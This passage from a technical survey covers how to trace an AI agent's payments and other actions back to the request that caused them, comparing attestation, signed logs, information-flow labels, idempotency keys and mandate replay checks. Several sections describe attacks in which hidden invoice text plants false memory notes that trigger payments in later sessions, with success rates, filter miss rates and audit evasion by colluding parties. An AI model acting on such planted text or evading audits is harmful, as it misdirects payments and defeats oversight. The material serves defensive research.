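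The next development phase is supposed to close part of this gap with "Execution Contexts", trusted components placed where an executor takes up work. Each would observe the handoff and sign a receipt identifying the previous checkpoint, the request or message taken up, and the executor. As of early December 2026, Gallo does not appear to have announced a PIC-X release after v0.2.3. The underlying library leaves revocation and the validation of relationship evidence to whoever deploys it, according to its documentation, *Crate pic_continuity*.

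### Remote attestation and trusted hardware

A bank has little reason to trust a supervisor program on another company's computers. Remote attestation can give the bank a reason by proving which program is running there. It usually relies on a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware feature that isolates a program from the rest of the machine. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes the procedure.

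1. The TEE loads the program and computes a measurement of it, *m*, which changes if anyone changes the program.
2. The program processes an input *x*, produces an output *r*, and computes *d* = Hash(*x*, *r*).
3. The TEE's attestation service signs a document containing *m* and *d*. The certificate for its key leads back to the platform's provider, such as Amazon for its Nitro Enclaves or Intel for its Trust Domain Extensions.
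4. The bank verifies the signature and compares *m* with the measurement of the published program. If they match, that program ran, and *x* and *r* were its real input and output.

The program's code has to be public so that the bank can check that it computes *d* correctly. The bank also has to trust the hardware and the company that makes it.

An agent can present a valid identity while running a compromised model on a machine that someone has tampered with, as *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) points out. Attestation covers this gap in ordinary credentials, but how much it helps depends on when the check takes place. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) compares an agent's model, tools and system prompt (its standing instructions) with approved versions just before the model runs. In its simulation, this happens only once, when a request first enters a group of cooperating organizations,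 so agents that receive the work later go unchecked. The simulation also makes the comparisons inside the same process and produces no signed reports, so a bank would have nothing to verify.

Even with perfect attestation of the accounts agent, the bank could not tell whose request the agent was following. The agent runs the same program, model and system prompt for Alice and for Bob, so *m* is the same for both and only the data differs. The value *d* covers the data, but if the input contained both requests, *d* proves only that the payment resulted from the combination. *AI Identity* (2026) makes the general point that a TEE faithfully runs whatever code it receives and cannot verify that the agent's intent was legitimate.

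Attestation is more useful for the conventional program around the model. Suppose that program gives each request its own prompt and attaches the request's identifier without involving the model. The bank can then confirm from the measurement that the code separating requests ran, and can use *d* to tie the payment to Alice's prompt. Someone still has to review the code, because *m* would change if an attacker replaced the program but would not show a bug in the approved one.

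*Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) proposes connecting the two kinds of evidence by adding a hash of a recent attestation result to the agent's signed record of an action and who authorized it. An investigator could then check the record's contents and whether it came from a genuine platform, but the link to Bob would still be the agent's own statement. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) instead presents AEGIS, a system that attests whether an agent's observed actions satisfy limits derived from its authorized job. AEGIS would find that a payment violated the limits on Alice's job, as long as it had linked the payment to that job.

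### Records signed by both sides

If the sender and the receiver of a message each keep a signed record of it, neither can deny or change the message on its own.

*PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) describes a general system for keeping verifiable message logs on computers, or nodes, under different owners. Each node keeps its log as a hash chain. When node A sends a message to node B, it logs the message and attaches a signed digest of its log. Node B verifies the digest, logs the message as received and returns a signed digest of its own log. Each node then has proof that the other recorded the message. A dishonest node might keep different logs for different nodes, so nodes forward the digests they receive to a set of witnesses, which check that all of a node's digests fit a single log.

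The witnesses also replay the log by running a reference copy of the node's software on the recorded inputs and comparing its outputs with the recorded ones. Any difference exposes a fault, provided that correct software always produces the same output from the same input. Faults may go undetected unless, for each node, the node itself or at least one of its witnesses is honest. The number of messages needed for full detection rises with the square of the number of nodes. Haeberlen and colleagues found the method practical for hundreds of nodes, and for more if users accept a small chance of missing a fault.

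A language model normally picks its words at random, so a witness could not just replay the accounts agent. The witness could instead replay only the program around the model, using logged model replies as inputs. This could expose a malicious program that attached Bob's token where the reference copy would attach Alice's, but it would not expose a bug that the reference copy shares or the effect of hidden text on the model's replies.

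Replay also cannot show that an input was true. In Haeberlen and colleagues' example, a faulty weather station reports a light breeze as a heavy gale, and only other evidence, such as a satellite image, would reveal the error. Similarly, if the accounts agent may choose which request to cite, replay cannot show that it cited the right one. PeerReview also finds faults only after they have affected an honest node. Haeberlen and colleagues warn that this is not enough where the damage is irreversible, as when a cash machine pays out money. The same applies to a bank transfer.

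*Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applies two-sided records to AI agents. Its protocol, TokenProv, lets a customer check the bill for an agent's use of language models. The agent's harness decides which model calls to make, a broker chooses a provider for each call, and the provider runs the model. Any of them might cheat. For example, the broker could bill for an expensive model but use a cheap one, or charge twice for one call and leave out another.

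The customer first signs an authorization that sets limits, such as the permitted models and the maximum cost. For every call, the harness and the broker both sign a handoff containing the request's identifier, a hash of the authorization, the call's identifier and a commitment to the content. The broker and the provider then sign a second handoff, which includes a hash of the first. All parties keep copies. Afterwards, an auditor matches every call that a provider accepted with exactly one receipt in the bill. If the broker leaves out a call, the provider can expose the omission by submitting its copy of the handoff.

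The overhead was low. With ordinary signed receipts from providers, throughput on five models was 94.4% to 107.4% of an unprotected system's (the figures above 100% reflect variation between runs). Work other than running the model took 54 to 66 milliseconds per request before the response was complete.

Du and colleagues also attacked the system with false records that had valid signatures. A simpler scheme that only checked individual signatures accepted the first false record in all 100 attempts. TokenProv rejected all 1,600 false records, but so did an intermediate scheme that checked two-sided handoffs and matched calls with receipts, so these attacks do not show a benefit from TokenProv's further checks. They also moved 1,500 genuine records from one request to another. All of these records passed checks in their original context, and TokenProv rejected them all because they belonged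 to a different request.

A two-sided record works only if a party that knows what happened keeps an honest copy. When the broker and the provider colluded, the harness's copy of its handoff contradicted them, and the auditor rejected all 500 attempts. The auditor accepted all 500 attempts when the harness and the broker hid a call together, and all 500 when the harness, broker and provider agreed on a consistent false story.

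In the Alice and Bob case, the agent may be the only party that knows which request produced the action. The payments service would countersign whatever request the agent cited, so the agent could cite the wrong one without an accomplice. TokenProv's guarantees are explicitly relative to the records the auditor has. A harness that serves two customers could presumably start a call under the wrong customer's authorization, as long as the call stayed within that customer's limits.

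TokenProv can also require stronger evidence from the provider, either through a TEE or a cryptographic proof that the reported usage matches what the model did. In the experiments, the proofs covered the arithmetic of the charges and some links between records, but not the model's execution. The TEE test covered only the signing of receipts.

### Whom the receiver trusts under each approach

Every approach works when the executor tracks its requests correctly and reports them truthfully, so the last column of the table covers only buggy, misled and malicious executors.

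| Approach | What the receiver checks | Whom it must trust | Which executor defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate instance for each request | The instance's certificate and key | The platform that starts, separates and destroys instances | None, unless a malicious one escapes or shares its key |
| A mediator | That the action came through the mediator | The mediator, and whatever tells it which execution made the call | Any of the three, if executions share a connection |
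| Signed identifiers and delegation chains | The issuer's signature, the permitted action and the request's identifier | The issuer, and the program that attaches the token | Buggy or malicious; misled if the model picks the token |
| Capabilities | That the capability covers the action | The grantor, and the program that selects the capability | Buggy or malicious; misled if the model picks the capability |
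| Boundary-witnessed checkpoints | The boundaries' signatures and the shrinking authority | Every boundary, and the gate that accepted the request | Any of the three, if one executor holds work from two requests |
| PIC-X v0.2.3 | The realm's signature | The realm, those who vouch for executors, and the token's holder | Buggy or malicious; misled if the model picks the token |
| Remote attestation alone | The measurement and the hardware provider's signature | The hardware provider and the code's reviewers | Buggy or misled, while running approved code |
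| Two-sided records | That both parties' records agree | At least one party that knows the truth | Buggy or malicious, if only the executor knows which request it served; misled if the model picks the request to cite |
| Reconstruction afterwards | Logs, prompts and text | Whoever recorded them | Malicious, if it can alter the records; buggy, if they lack full prompts |

A company can combine these methods. For example, a bank could accept a token that an attested supervisor attaches to messages from a sandbox serving one request. The bank would have to trust the hardware provider, the token's issuer and the people who reviewed the supervisor, but not the agent.

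### A test that would separate the approaches

The published experiments mostly measure whether a system detects altered, missing or misplaced records. A more decisive test would keep every record valid and vary only the cause of the action. In each trial, one agent would handle Alice's and Bob's requests at the same time, and the payments service would receive the same message, "pay invoice 17". In half the trials, Bob would ask the agent to pay immediately, and Alice's invoice would be harmless. In the other half, Bob would ask the agent to wait for the goods, but Alice's invoice would contain hidden instructions to pay at once. Bob's credential would permit the payment in both cases, so the service could not pass the test by checking permissions alone.

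Testers would count the wrong payments the service accepted and the right ones it refused. To confirm that the hidden text was the cause, they could rerun each trial many times without it. They would repeat the test with an agent program that sometimes swaps the two requests' records, and with a malicious one that may use any credential it holds. To vary how isolated the requests are, they would also run them in separate sandboxes, in one process with separate prompts, and together in one prompt.

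The last variation most directly tests whether Gallo's checkpoints add evidence of their own. If they stopped the wrong payments even when both requests shared a prompt, observing handoffs would provide evidence that isolation does not. If they succeeded only with separate sandboxes, the evidence would come from the isolation, and the checkpoints would pass it to the payments service. The second result seems much more likely, because a checkpoint outside the model can record that both requests went in and one payment came out, but not which request the model acted on.

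## When one request influences another through shared memory or files

Separate sandboxes keep Alice's and Bob's requests apart only if no data passes between them. But many agents keep memory between requests and share files, databases and queues. Suppose the accounts agent runs each request in its own container with its own key, but both containers can read and write the same folder of notes. Bob has asked the agent to pay invoice 17 once the goods arrive. Alice asks it to summarize the same invoice, which contains a hidden claim that the goods have arrived. While handling her request, the agent saves the note "Invoice 17: goods received." The payments service can't block this step because Alice's request never attempts a payment.

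An hour later, Bob's execution reads the note and pays. The payment message comes from Bob's container with the token for Bob's request, and every recorded step leads back to Bob. The payments service's checks all pass, even though the money went out early because of something that happened in Alice's execution. Causal attribution has failed because no record connects the payment to Alice's request.

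Signing the note would not help. *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) points out that a summary an agent writes after reading hostile text is a genuine output of that agent, so a signature check cannot distinguish it from a harmless summary.

### How stored text enters a later execution

In *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) divide this kind of attack into four stages. They tested five models on 486 cases set in online shopping, travel and finance. After the first session, they deleted the conversation and kept only what the agent had stored, then started a new session with a harmless request.

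| Stage | In the running example | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Injection | The agent reads the hidden line | Starting point |
| Persistence | Alice's execution saves the note | 77.4% of attempts |
| Incorporation | Bob's execution loads the note | 86.3% of saved items |
| Activation | Bob's execution pays early | 64.6% of loaded items |

On average, 41.9% of attempts got through every stage. Text that the agent stored where it loads by default always reached the later session, while text that the agent had to search for did so only about half the time, mostly because the agent never searched.

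False facts, such as Alice's note, were the most effective, succeeding in 73.6% of attempts, against 35.5% for attempts to change the agent's actions and 6.8% for attempts to change its preferences. Four widely used filters for prompt injection caught at most 14.8% of the attacks in the first session and 36.2% in the second. A filter that looks for suspicious instructions would be unlikely to flag "goods received".

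### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow tracking attaches labels to data and updates them as a program copies and combines the data. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) traces the idea to Dorothy Denning's 1976 work. Confidentiality labels limit who may receive the data, and integrity labels record how much to trust it.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, apply this to agents in a Microsoft system called FIDES. One of their integrity labels is the set of people who could have contributed to a piece of data. When a program combines two pieces, the result gets the union of their labels. With W for this set, the running example gives

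W(note) = {Alice, supplier}, W(Bob's request) = {Bob},

W(payment) = {Alice, supplier, Bob}.

The company could allow a payment only if its label lists nobody except Bob, the supplier and the warehouse. The program around the model would then block this payment because the label also lists Alice, even though Bob's credentials are valid.

In an ordinary program, a tracker can follow each value separately, but a language model's reply may depend on anything in its context. FIDES therefore gives the reply the combined label of the whole context. This is safe, but labels soon spread too far. If every execution reads the shared notes and adds one, the hundredth note has the labels of everyone behind the first 99 notes, and the rule above would block nearly every payment. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this label explosion. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure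 Autonomy* (2026) notes that labels can also disappear when a model paraphrases or combines its inputs.

FIDES slows the spread of restrictive labels by hiding data from the main model. If a tool result would make the context's label more restrictive, FIDES stores the result in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading it. On the AgentDojo benchmark, FIDES with suitable policies stopped every attack. It also completed on average 8% more tasks than a basic agent under the same kind of enforcement when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used o1.

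When the agent needs to know what a variable contains, a second model with no access to tools can read it and answer in a fixed format. A policy may then treat a yes-or-no answer as trusted even if the source is untrusted, because an attacker can convey little in one bit. But for invoice 17, a false "yes" to "Have the goods arrived?" is enough to release the money.

Influence can also pass through a decision, even if the agent copies no text. The formal guarantee for FIDES covers direct flows of data, but not what the agent's choice of calls reveals. *SPA* (2026) is a later system for agents that work across several queries. It has the model write a plan first, then gives each conditional step the label of its condition. If Bob's plan is "pay if the notes confirm delivery", the payment inherits the notes' label even though it contains none of their words.

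*MemLineage* shows how hard it is to avoid both errors at once. For each new entry in an agent's memory, it records which earlier entries were in the model's context and gives each a weight between 0 and 1 for its influence. The new entry inherits the least trusted label among the sources whose weight exceeds a threshold. If every source gets a weight of 1, the labels spread to everything. If another model estimates the weights, a label can be lost partway through a chain of entries. In one of Ouyang and Hou's scenarios, the first link has a weight of 0.9 and each later link has 0.7 times the weight of the one before, so the fifth has about 0.22. A threshold of 0.3 would lose the label at the fifth link, and by default the system treats an entry with no source above the threshold as trusted.

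*MemLineage* also classes all users' prompts as trusted. That suits an agent with one user, but it would not stop a false statement that Alice typed herself from influencing Bob's payment. Distinguishing between users requires labels that identify them, like the sets of contributors in FIDES.

### NeuroTaint's graph across sessions

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, which keeps labels after a session ends so that they can be used in later ones. It audits an agent's logs after the event, looking for paths from untrusted sources, such as web pages, to sensitive actions, such as sending an email.

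NeuroTaint builds a graph in which each node records a tool call, its arguments, its session and the labels of the data involved. When the agent saves something to memory, NeuroTaint stores the labels with the content and writes the graph to disk. When a later session retrieves the content, NeuroTaint restores the labels, so the graph connects the two sessions. In the running example, the graph would link the invoice to Alice's note and the note to Bob's payment.

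Such a link shows only that the note could have influenced the payment. When NeuroTaint reaches a sensitive action, it therefore looks for the source's content in the action's arguments, by exact match, partial overlap or similarity of meaning. If it finds nothing, it gives a language model the agent's history with the source replaced by neutral text and asks whether the agent would still have taken the action. This takes less computation than rerunning the agent, but the answer is only a prediction.

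Cai and colleagues built TaintBench, a benchmark of 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks. In half of the scenarios, untrusted content reaches or influences the sensitive action.

| | NeuroTaint | FIDES |
|---|---|---|
| Real flows found, out of 200 | 187 | 108 |
| False alarms, out of 200 | 16 | 106 |
| F1 score (combines missed flows and false alarms) | 0.928 | 0.522 |

A program that flagged every scenario would score 0.667, so FIDES's result is worse than it may look. But FIDES is meant to block risky actions as they happen, and for that purpose any path from an untrusted source to a sensitive action is a reason to intervene. TaintBench counts flagging such a path as a false alarm if nothing harmful traveled along it. On InjecAgent, an existing benchmark of unsafe actions, the two systems scored almost the same.

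NeuroTaint's advantage is clearest in the cases closest to Alice's note. It found 28 of the 30 flows that crossed between sessions or agents, and 37 of the 40 in which the source changed the agent's decision without any of its text appearing in the action. In one scenario, an agent stores a confidential forecast on the first day and puts it into a report on the fourth, when FIDES no longer has a record of the source.

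Most of NeuroTaint's false alarms came from actions that shared a topic with the source or relied on the model's prior knowledge. Shared topics could be a problem for invoices, because any note about invoice 17 shares a topic with the payment of invoice 17, whether or not it led to the payment. The audit added only 0.25 seconds per run on average, but it happens after the action and needs complete logs, including the model's reasoning.

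### Showing the agent where a file came from

An agent might use a stored file more carefully if it knew where the file came from. *Understanding and Mitigating Cross-Session Attacks via Persistent Artifacts in Agent Skill Composition* (Liao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on agents that load skills, which are packages of instructions and code for particular kinds of task. In the attacks, one malicious skill makes the agent write misleading content into a file or database, and another leads it to rely on that content in a later session. Across seven models and 270 cases, the attacks succeeded in 46.7% to 77.4% of runs, depending on the model. In 53% of all runs the agent also completed the user's task, so a user who checked only the result might not have noticed the attack.

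The SkillRelayGuard defense creates a provenance record at the end of each session. A language model identifies which skills influenced which files. For each link, the model must cite an instruction in the skill, a tool call that carried it out, and the resulting change in the file. Ordinary software checks that the cited evidence exists, then stores the record, along with a hash of the file, where the agent cannot alter it. When a later session reads the same version of the file, the agent also receives the record and a reminder that requests in the file do not extend what the user authorized.

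Before an agent takes certain actions, a separate model checks whether the user's task permits the action, whether the data is appropriate for the recipient, and whether the original documents support the claims the agent relies on. The agent must wait for this review but may overrule it.

Across three agent programs, SkillRelayGuard reduced successful attacks from 69.5% to 10.9% and raised the share of completed tasks from 79.6% to 87.5%. On one of the three, Liao and colleagues also tested the parts separately:

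| Defense | Successful attacks | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.4% | 85.6% |
| Provenance shown when the agent reads a file | 73.3% | 93.3% |
| Review before the action | 25.9% | 95.2% |
| Both | 17.4% | 90.4% |

Telling the agent where a file came from did little to protect against attacks. The reviewer provided most of the protection, but it could also consult the provenance records, so the records may have contributed more than the second row suggests. The results could somewhat overstate the defense's effectiveness, because GPT-5.4 served both as the reviewer and as the judge of whether an attack had succeeded. The defense used only 4.3% of all tokens but took about 92 seconds per case, or 40% of the running time.

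For Bob's payment, learning that the note came from Alice's execution would matter mainly as a reason to check the warehouse's own records.

### A flawless lineage that rests on old data

Shared data can also cause a wrong action when nobody has lied and every record is accurate. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (Khan, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a trip date of June 14 and spends several seconds drafting a flight booking. Meanwhile, the user changes the date to June 21 through another agent. The first agent then books the flight for June 14. No component has malfunctioned, and the booking's lineage correctly leads back to the user's request.

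Khan defines four such anomalies:

| Anomaly | What happens | In the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Stale generation | An agent acts on a value that another agent changed while the first was generating its output | Bob's execution pays an amount that a colleague has just corrected |
| Phantom tool | An agent chooses a tool that disappears before the call | The company withdraws the payment tool while the agent is preparing to use it |
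| Causal cascade | An agent builds on a step that the system later cancels, but its own step stands | The agent pays on the basis of an approval entry that the system then rolls back |
| Tool-effect reordering | The system carries out effects in a different order from the one the agent intended | The payment goes out before the new account number takes effect |

Databases have long had similar problems. Agents make them harder to manage because a model may act seconds or minutes after reading, and because nobody can take back a payment or an email.

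To confirm that these anomalies can occur, Khan described the system in TLA+, a language for specifying a system's possible states and the steps between them. A program called TLC then searched small versions, with at most two agents and four operations, and found a sequence of steps that produced each anomaly. In the sequence for stale generation, one agent reads an empty cell at time 0, another writes a value there at time 1, and the first commits work at time 2 that still relies on the cell being empty. The same sequence is possible in any larger system because the extra agents can stay idle. Khan also used a proof tool, Verus, to show that a detector program finds every stale generation in a log, with no false positives.

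Locking and snapshot isolation are the two usual ways to prevent stale generation. With locking, an agent reserves the data before reading it, and other agents cannot change it until the work is done. With snapshot isolation, agents work without locks, but the system rejects a result at commit if the data has changed since the agent read it. Khan compared both with an unprotected system in 900 sessions on GPT-4o and repeated the cost measurements on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

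In a task where three agents handled a support ticket, stale generation occurred in 33% of the unprotected GPT-4o sessions. Locking eliminated it but raised the cost by 62% on GPT-4o and 124% on Claude. With snapshot isolation, it still occurred in 3% of sessions, because the method did not check agents that only read data and passed on their conclusions. Snapshot isolation's cost was indistinguishable from the unprotected system's, although in a more sensitive comparison it used about 8% more tokens on one other task. When many agents compete for the same data, each rejection requires roughly one repeated generation, so if the system rejects a tenth of the results, token use rises by about 11%.

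It is unclear how often this happens in practice. Khan found no stale generation in 600 logs from existing multi-agent systems, few of which had agents reading and writing the same data. In test scenarios modeled on published templates, it occurred in 90 of 100 sessions with a shared workspace and in none of 500 without one. Many stale reads were harmless. Giving the current text to a reviewing agent changed its decision in all 43 cases, but giving it to an agent writing its own text did not change what that agent did in any of 100 cases.

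The payments service can guard against stale data if "pay invoice 17" includes the version number of the invoice record that the agent read. Just before paying, the service compares that number with the current version number and refuses if they differ. This check would not catch Alice's note, which is false but up to date.

### Keeping no state, or controlling every store

Supporters of isolation can answer that the two containers should never have shared a folder. If each execution starts with only its request and deletes its notes when it ends, Alice's note can never reach Bob, but the agent also can't learn from earlier work or continue a long task after an interruption. Giving each person a separate memory preserves some of these abilities, but a note left by Bob's own request for a summary could still mislead the agent when it handles his later request for payment.

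Isolation also cannot extend to data that agents must share. Every agent working on invoice 17 needs the same record of its amount and whether the company has paid it. *CoAgent* (2026) reviews the usual ways to stop agents from interfering with each other through such data. Running one agent at a time loses the benefit of having several. Assigning each agent its own part of the data requires knowing in advance what it will write, which is often impossible. Giving each agent a copy and merging the changes later still lets agents act on outdated values.

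Supporters of mediation would keep the shared memory and put a checking component in front of it. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) takes this view, arguing that without mandatory labels on what agents write and retrieve, leaks between sessions become the default. *AgentKernel* (2026) labels each memory entry separately, so that one untrusted entry doesn't make a whole session untrusted. The component has to cover every file, database and queue that two executions can both reach, because information can still pass between them through a single uncovered folder.

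Somebody must also decide when an untrusted note may become trusted. In *PerMIT* (2026), a note becomes trusted only after the system displays its exact text and receives a confirmation, so the protection is only as good as the decision to confirm. If Bob has to confirm every note his agent uses, he will probably stop reading them. Mistakes are also hard to undo, especially once agents have passed a false note to others. A graph like NeuroTaint's could help find the notes and actions that came from it.

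*MemLineage* offers a narrower rule that blocks fewer legitimate actions. For each important argument of a tool call, the company specifies which sources may supply it. For example, the recipient of a transfer may come from a trusted bill but not from an outsider's to-do list. If the agent proposes a value from the wrong source, the system can substitute one from an approved source. This would protect the amount and the account number on invoice 17, but Alice's note affected only when the agent paid.

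A macaroon that requires the warehouse's confirmation would prevent the action from happening before the warehouse confirms, regardless of what is in the notes, and nobody would have to trace where the note came from. But this works only for conditions that Bob or the company thought to specify in advance.

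## Retries, parallel branches and actions with several causes

Lineage is easiest to define when each step leads to exactly one next step. But agents often repeat calls that seem to have failed, divide work between subagents, and combine material from several requests.

Suppose invoice 17 is for €1,000, and the supplier wants half paid to its own account and half to a lender. Bob asks the accounts agent to make both payments, and the agent starts a subagent for each. The subagent paying the supplier gets no answer from the payments service in time, so it sends the call again. Later the agent writes a report on the invoice, using the subagents' results and the summary it wrote for Alice.

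The payments service now has to decide whether the repeated call is a new payment, how much the two subagents may spend together, and whose authority covers anything the agent does based on the report.

### When a payment call times out

A timeout does not show whether the payment happened. If the payments service never received the call, giving up leaves the supplier unpaid. If the service made the payment but its response was lost, retrying pays the supplier twice.

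The subagent could look for the payment first and retry only if it finds none. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) describes a test in which this precaution failed. Claude Opus 5.5 tried to publish an announcement on LinkedIn, and the call timed out. The model listed the account's posts and then published again. But the original call was only slow. It took effect 90 seconds into the test, so the announcement appeared twice.

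The usual remedy is an idempotency key. An operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. The caller attaches a key to its first call and sends the same key with every retry. The service stores the key with the result and, if the key arrives again, returns the stored result instead of paying again. In another run of the same test, the model supplied a key from the start, and its retry did no harm even though the model had not checked anything.

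The service has to store the idempotency key and make the payment in a single atomic step, or a crash between the two could still cause a second payment. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) found this kind of fault in the protocol MPP, where a retry after a lost response could charge for the same request twice. Another protocol, ACP, requires a key in its ordinary web interface but not in its version for MCP tools, so a call can comply with the protocol and still be unsafe to repeat.

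Keys also expire. According to *The Defect Is in the Arithmetic Between the Files* (2026), an IETF draft on idempotency keys lets each server decide how long to keep them and gives callers no way to check that their retries fit within that time. If the subagent stops on Friday and resumes on Monday, the payments service may no longer recognize its key.

Restarting an agent from a saved state is particularly risky. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) describes an invoice workflow in LangGraph, a common agent framework. The workflow saves its state after the user approves a payment and again after the payment step finishes. If it fails between the payment and the second save, it resumes from the first save, where the payment still appears pending, and pays again under the same approval. This happens because the repeated call has no stable key to identify it as a duplicate.

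### What the key has to identify

A key must stay the same across all attempts at one payment and differ between separate payments. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes it from the action itself:

*k* = hash(agent, action type, content, time interval)

This formula can give a retry a new key or give calls from two different requests the same key. If the subagent makes its first attempt just before an interval ends and its retry just after, the keys differ and the supplier is paid twice, receiving €1,000. If hidden text in Alice's invoice leads the agent to send the same payment as Bob's within one interval, the keys match. Suppose the agent attaches Bob's token to the call that Alice's request caused, so the payments service accepts it. When Bob's own call arrives, the service treats it as a repeat and reports success. The supplier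 gets the right amount, but Bob's execution records the payment as its own even though Alice's request caused it.

The company could instead have the agent's program build a key from the lineage identifier of Bob's request and a number for each intended payment, and save the key before the first attempt. The key would then survive a restart and distinguish Bob's payments from anyone else's. But a program that had mixed up the two requests would still attach the wrong key.

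The formula lacks what *Agent Mesh* (Shaikh, Bombarde and Pathak, 2026) calls "identity adequacy", an identifier's ability to distinguish things that differ. The paper studied 147 incidents on a platform whose agents write, test and repair software, and traced failures in five of the platform's subsystems to inadequate identifiers. For example, the platform treated every component that had tests for a failing scenario as a possible cause of the failure. A fault in two components therefore led five components to make repairs, and three of the five damaged working code.

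Their companion requirement, "evidence adequacy", applies to the evidence a system uses to decide whether to stop, retry or assign blame. That evidence must be able to change, must relate to what it is supposed to measure, and must come out the same under identical conditions. The platform's stall detector violated this requirement by comparing the names of failing checks between rounds of repair. The name stayed the same however many defects the agent had fixed, so the detector declared every such repair stalled in the third round. One run fell from six completed components to three. Guards that look only for errors failed to stop an agent that made the same call 54 times in 11 minutes, because every call succeeded.

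Shaikh and colleagues also explain why an agent's work is harder to deduplicate than an ordinary program's. Programmers attach idempotency keys to operations they know about in advance, but an agent chooses its operations as it runs, so the code has no place to attach one. The agent also composes its actions afresh on each run, so a second attempt at the supplier's payment might have a differently worded reference, which would change any key computed from the content.

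The platform successfully deduplicated the recovery actions that its developers had listed beforehand. The failure came from an unlisted kind of operation. Six runs of one task left 21 events in a log outside the area that the platform cleaned up, so a test that expected exactly one event kept failing, although the component under test was correct. Database writes, software installations and paid calls to model providers also had no protection against duplicates.

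The proposed remedy, which Shaikh and colleagues have specified but not built, is a ledger that stores a fingerprint of every completed effect and compares later attempts with those fingerprints. Their study records one system's failures, as diagnosed by that system's builders, and contains no controlled experiment. It is good evidence that these failures occur, since the team often confirmed a cause by undoing the fix and reproducing the failure, but it does not measure how much the remedies help. Payments are easier to handle than most actions, because the company knows in advance that they matter and the payments service can refuse any call without a key.

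### Replaying a payment mandate

An attacker may deliberately repeat a valid call. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, lets agents pay without a person present. The agent presents a mandate, a signed credential that authorizes a particular transaction and expires after a set time.

Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols*, a study from eBay, describe four ways to misuse a mandate while it is valid:

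- An attacker or a faulty scheduler submits it again for the same task.
- Someone redirects it to a different task or merchant.
- Details of the mandate leak, for example through logging, and someone uses them to authorize an unintended action.
- Someone with access to monitoring data copies a whole mandate and replays it.

AP2's signatures and expiry times do not stop these attacks. The specification does not require verifiers to reject a mandate they have already accepted, or to confirm at the moment of payment that the mandate is for the merchant being paid. The second check matters when many merchants share one payment processor.

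Lan and colleagues add a verifier between the agent and the payment system. After checking the signature and the mandate's age, it computes a hash of the context,

*H* = SHA256(task ‖ agent ‖ merchant ‖ scope),

and compares it with the hash in the signed mandate. It then looks up the mandate's nonce in a registry and, in the same indivisible operation, marks the nonce as used. If the nonce is already there, the verifier rejects the request. The registry can delete a nonce after a fixed window, 60 seconds in their main design, because the mandate is too old to use by then. Bob would therefore have to issue his mandate when the goods arrive, not when he first asks for the payment.

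In simulated attacks, a verifier that checked only signatures and expiry stopped none, and the full design stopped all of them. Testing the two added checks separately showed that each covers a different kind of attack:

| Checks in addition to signature and expiry | Replay in the same context | Replay in another context | Redirected context |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Not stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped |
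| Context hash | Not stopped | Stopped | Stopped |
| Single-use nonce | Stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped |
| Both | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |

Verification took about 3.7 to 3.8 milliseconds at 10,000 requests per second. Checking the signature took 2.5 milliseconds, so the new checks added only about 1.2 milliseconds. The registry used roughly 12 MB at its peak.

The perfect score shows that the checks work as designed, since each attack changes exactly the value that one of them tests. The score also depends on strongly consistent registry storage, so that two servers never both read a nonce as unused, and on roughly synchronized clocks.

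The design makes legitimate retries difficult. The verifier marks the nonce as used before it forwards the payment, so if the connection fails at that point, the mandate is used up and the supplier has not been paid. When the subagent tries again, the verifier returns "Replay Detected", which does not show whether the payment went through. An idempotency key at the payments service would let the subagent find out.

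The context hash includes the task, but it can separate Bob's request from Alice's only if the verifier can determine which task an incoming call belongs to. Lan and colleagues give the agent's identity, the merchant's address and the requested operation as examples of what the verifier can observe, but they don't list the task. If the agent supplies the task, it can name Bob's task for a payment that Alice's request caused. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that the verifier cannot stop a legitimate agent from using a valid mandate for the wrong purpose after a prompt injection.

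### Two subagents continuing one step

Single-use checkpoints cause a different problem when the accounts agent divides Bob's work between two subagents. Gallo's design allows each checkpoint only one accepted successor, which the boundaries enforce with a shared register. Because both subagents continue the same step, the register would accept whichever arrived first and refuse the other, even though Bob asked for both payments.

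PIC-X, the open-source implementation, has no such register and accepts several successors by design. Gallo points out that the branches still cannot gain authority from each other, because each one gets at most what its own predecessor had. His rules for valid steps apply separately along every path from the original request to the end of a branch. However, PIC-X cannot distinguish an intended second branch from a replayed checkpoint. Gallo suggests that any later replay protection should apply to one observed delivery of the work, so that it can reject a duplicate delivery without blocking other branches.

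Parallel branches can together exceed a request's limit even if each branch stays within it. If Bob's request allows payments of up to €1,000 and both subagents inherit that limit, neither has more authority than Bob's request, but together they can spend €2,000. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) therefore requires the budgets of parallel branches to add up to no more than the parent's remaining budget, for example €500 for each subagent. It also requires the system to update the parent's remaining budget in indivisible steps.

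A register and a shared budget both require servers to agree. Suppose the company runs boundaries in Dublin and Frankfurt, and the same checkpoint reaches both while the link between them is down. Dublin cannot check whether Frankfurt has already accepted a successor. If both go ahead, the checkpoint has two successors. To prevent this, at least one must wait or refuse, which may delay a legitimate payment. Gallo describes this as a choice between consistency and availability that every such deployment faces. With three or more servers, the group that can still reach a majority could continue, but the rest would have to wait.

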